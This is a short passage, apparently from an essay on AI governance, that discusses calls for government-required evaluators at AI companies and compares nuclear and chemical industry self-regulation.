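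Part of the reply is that Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at other leading companies. Older industries offer some support for combining voluntary action with government requirements. Askell and colleagues compare the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which inspects power plants and spreads good practice, with a similar programme in the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful. One possible reason is that, unlike the chemical programme, it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.
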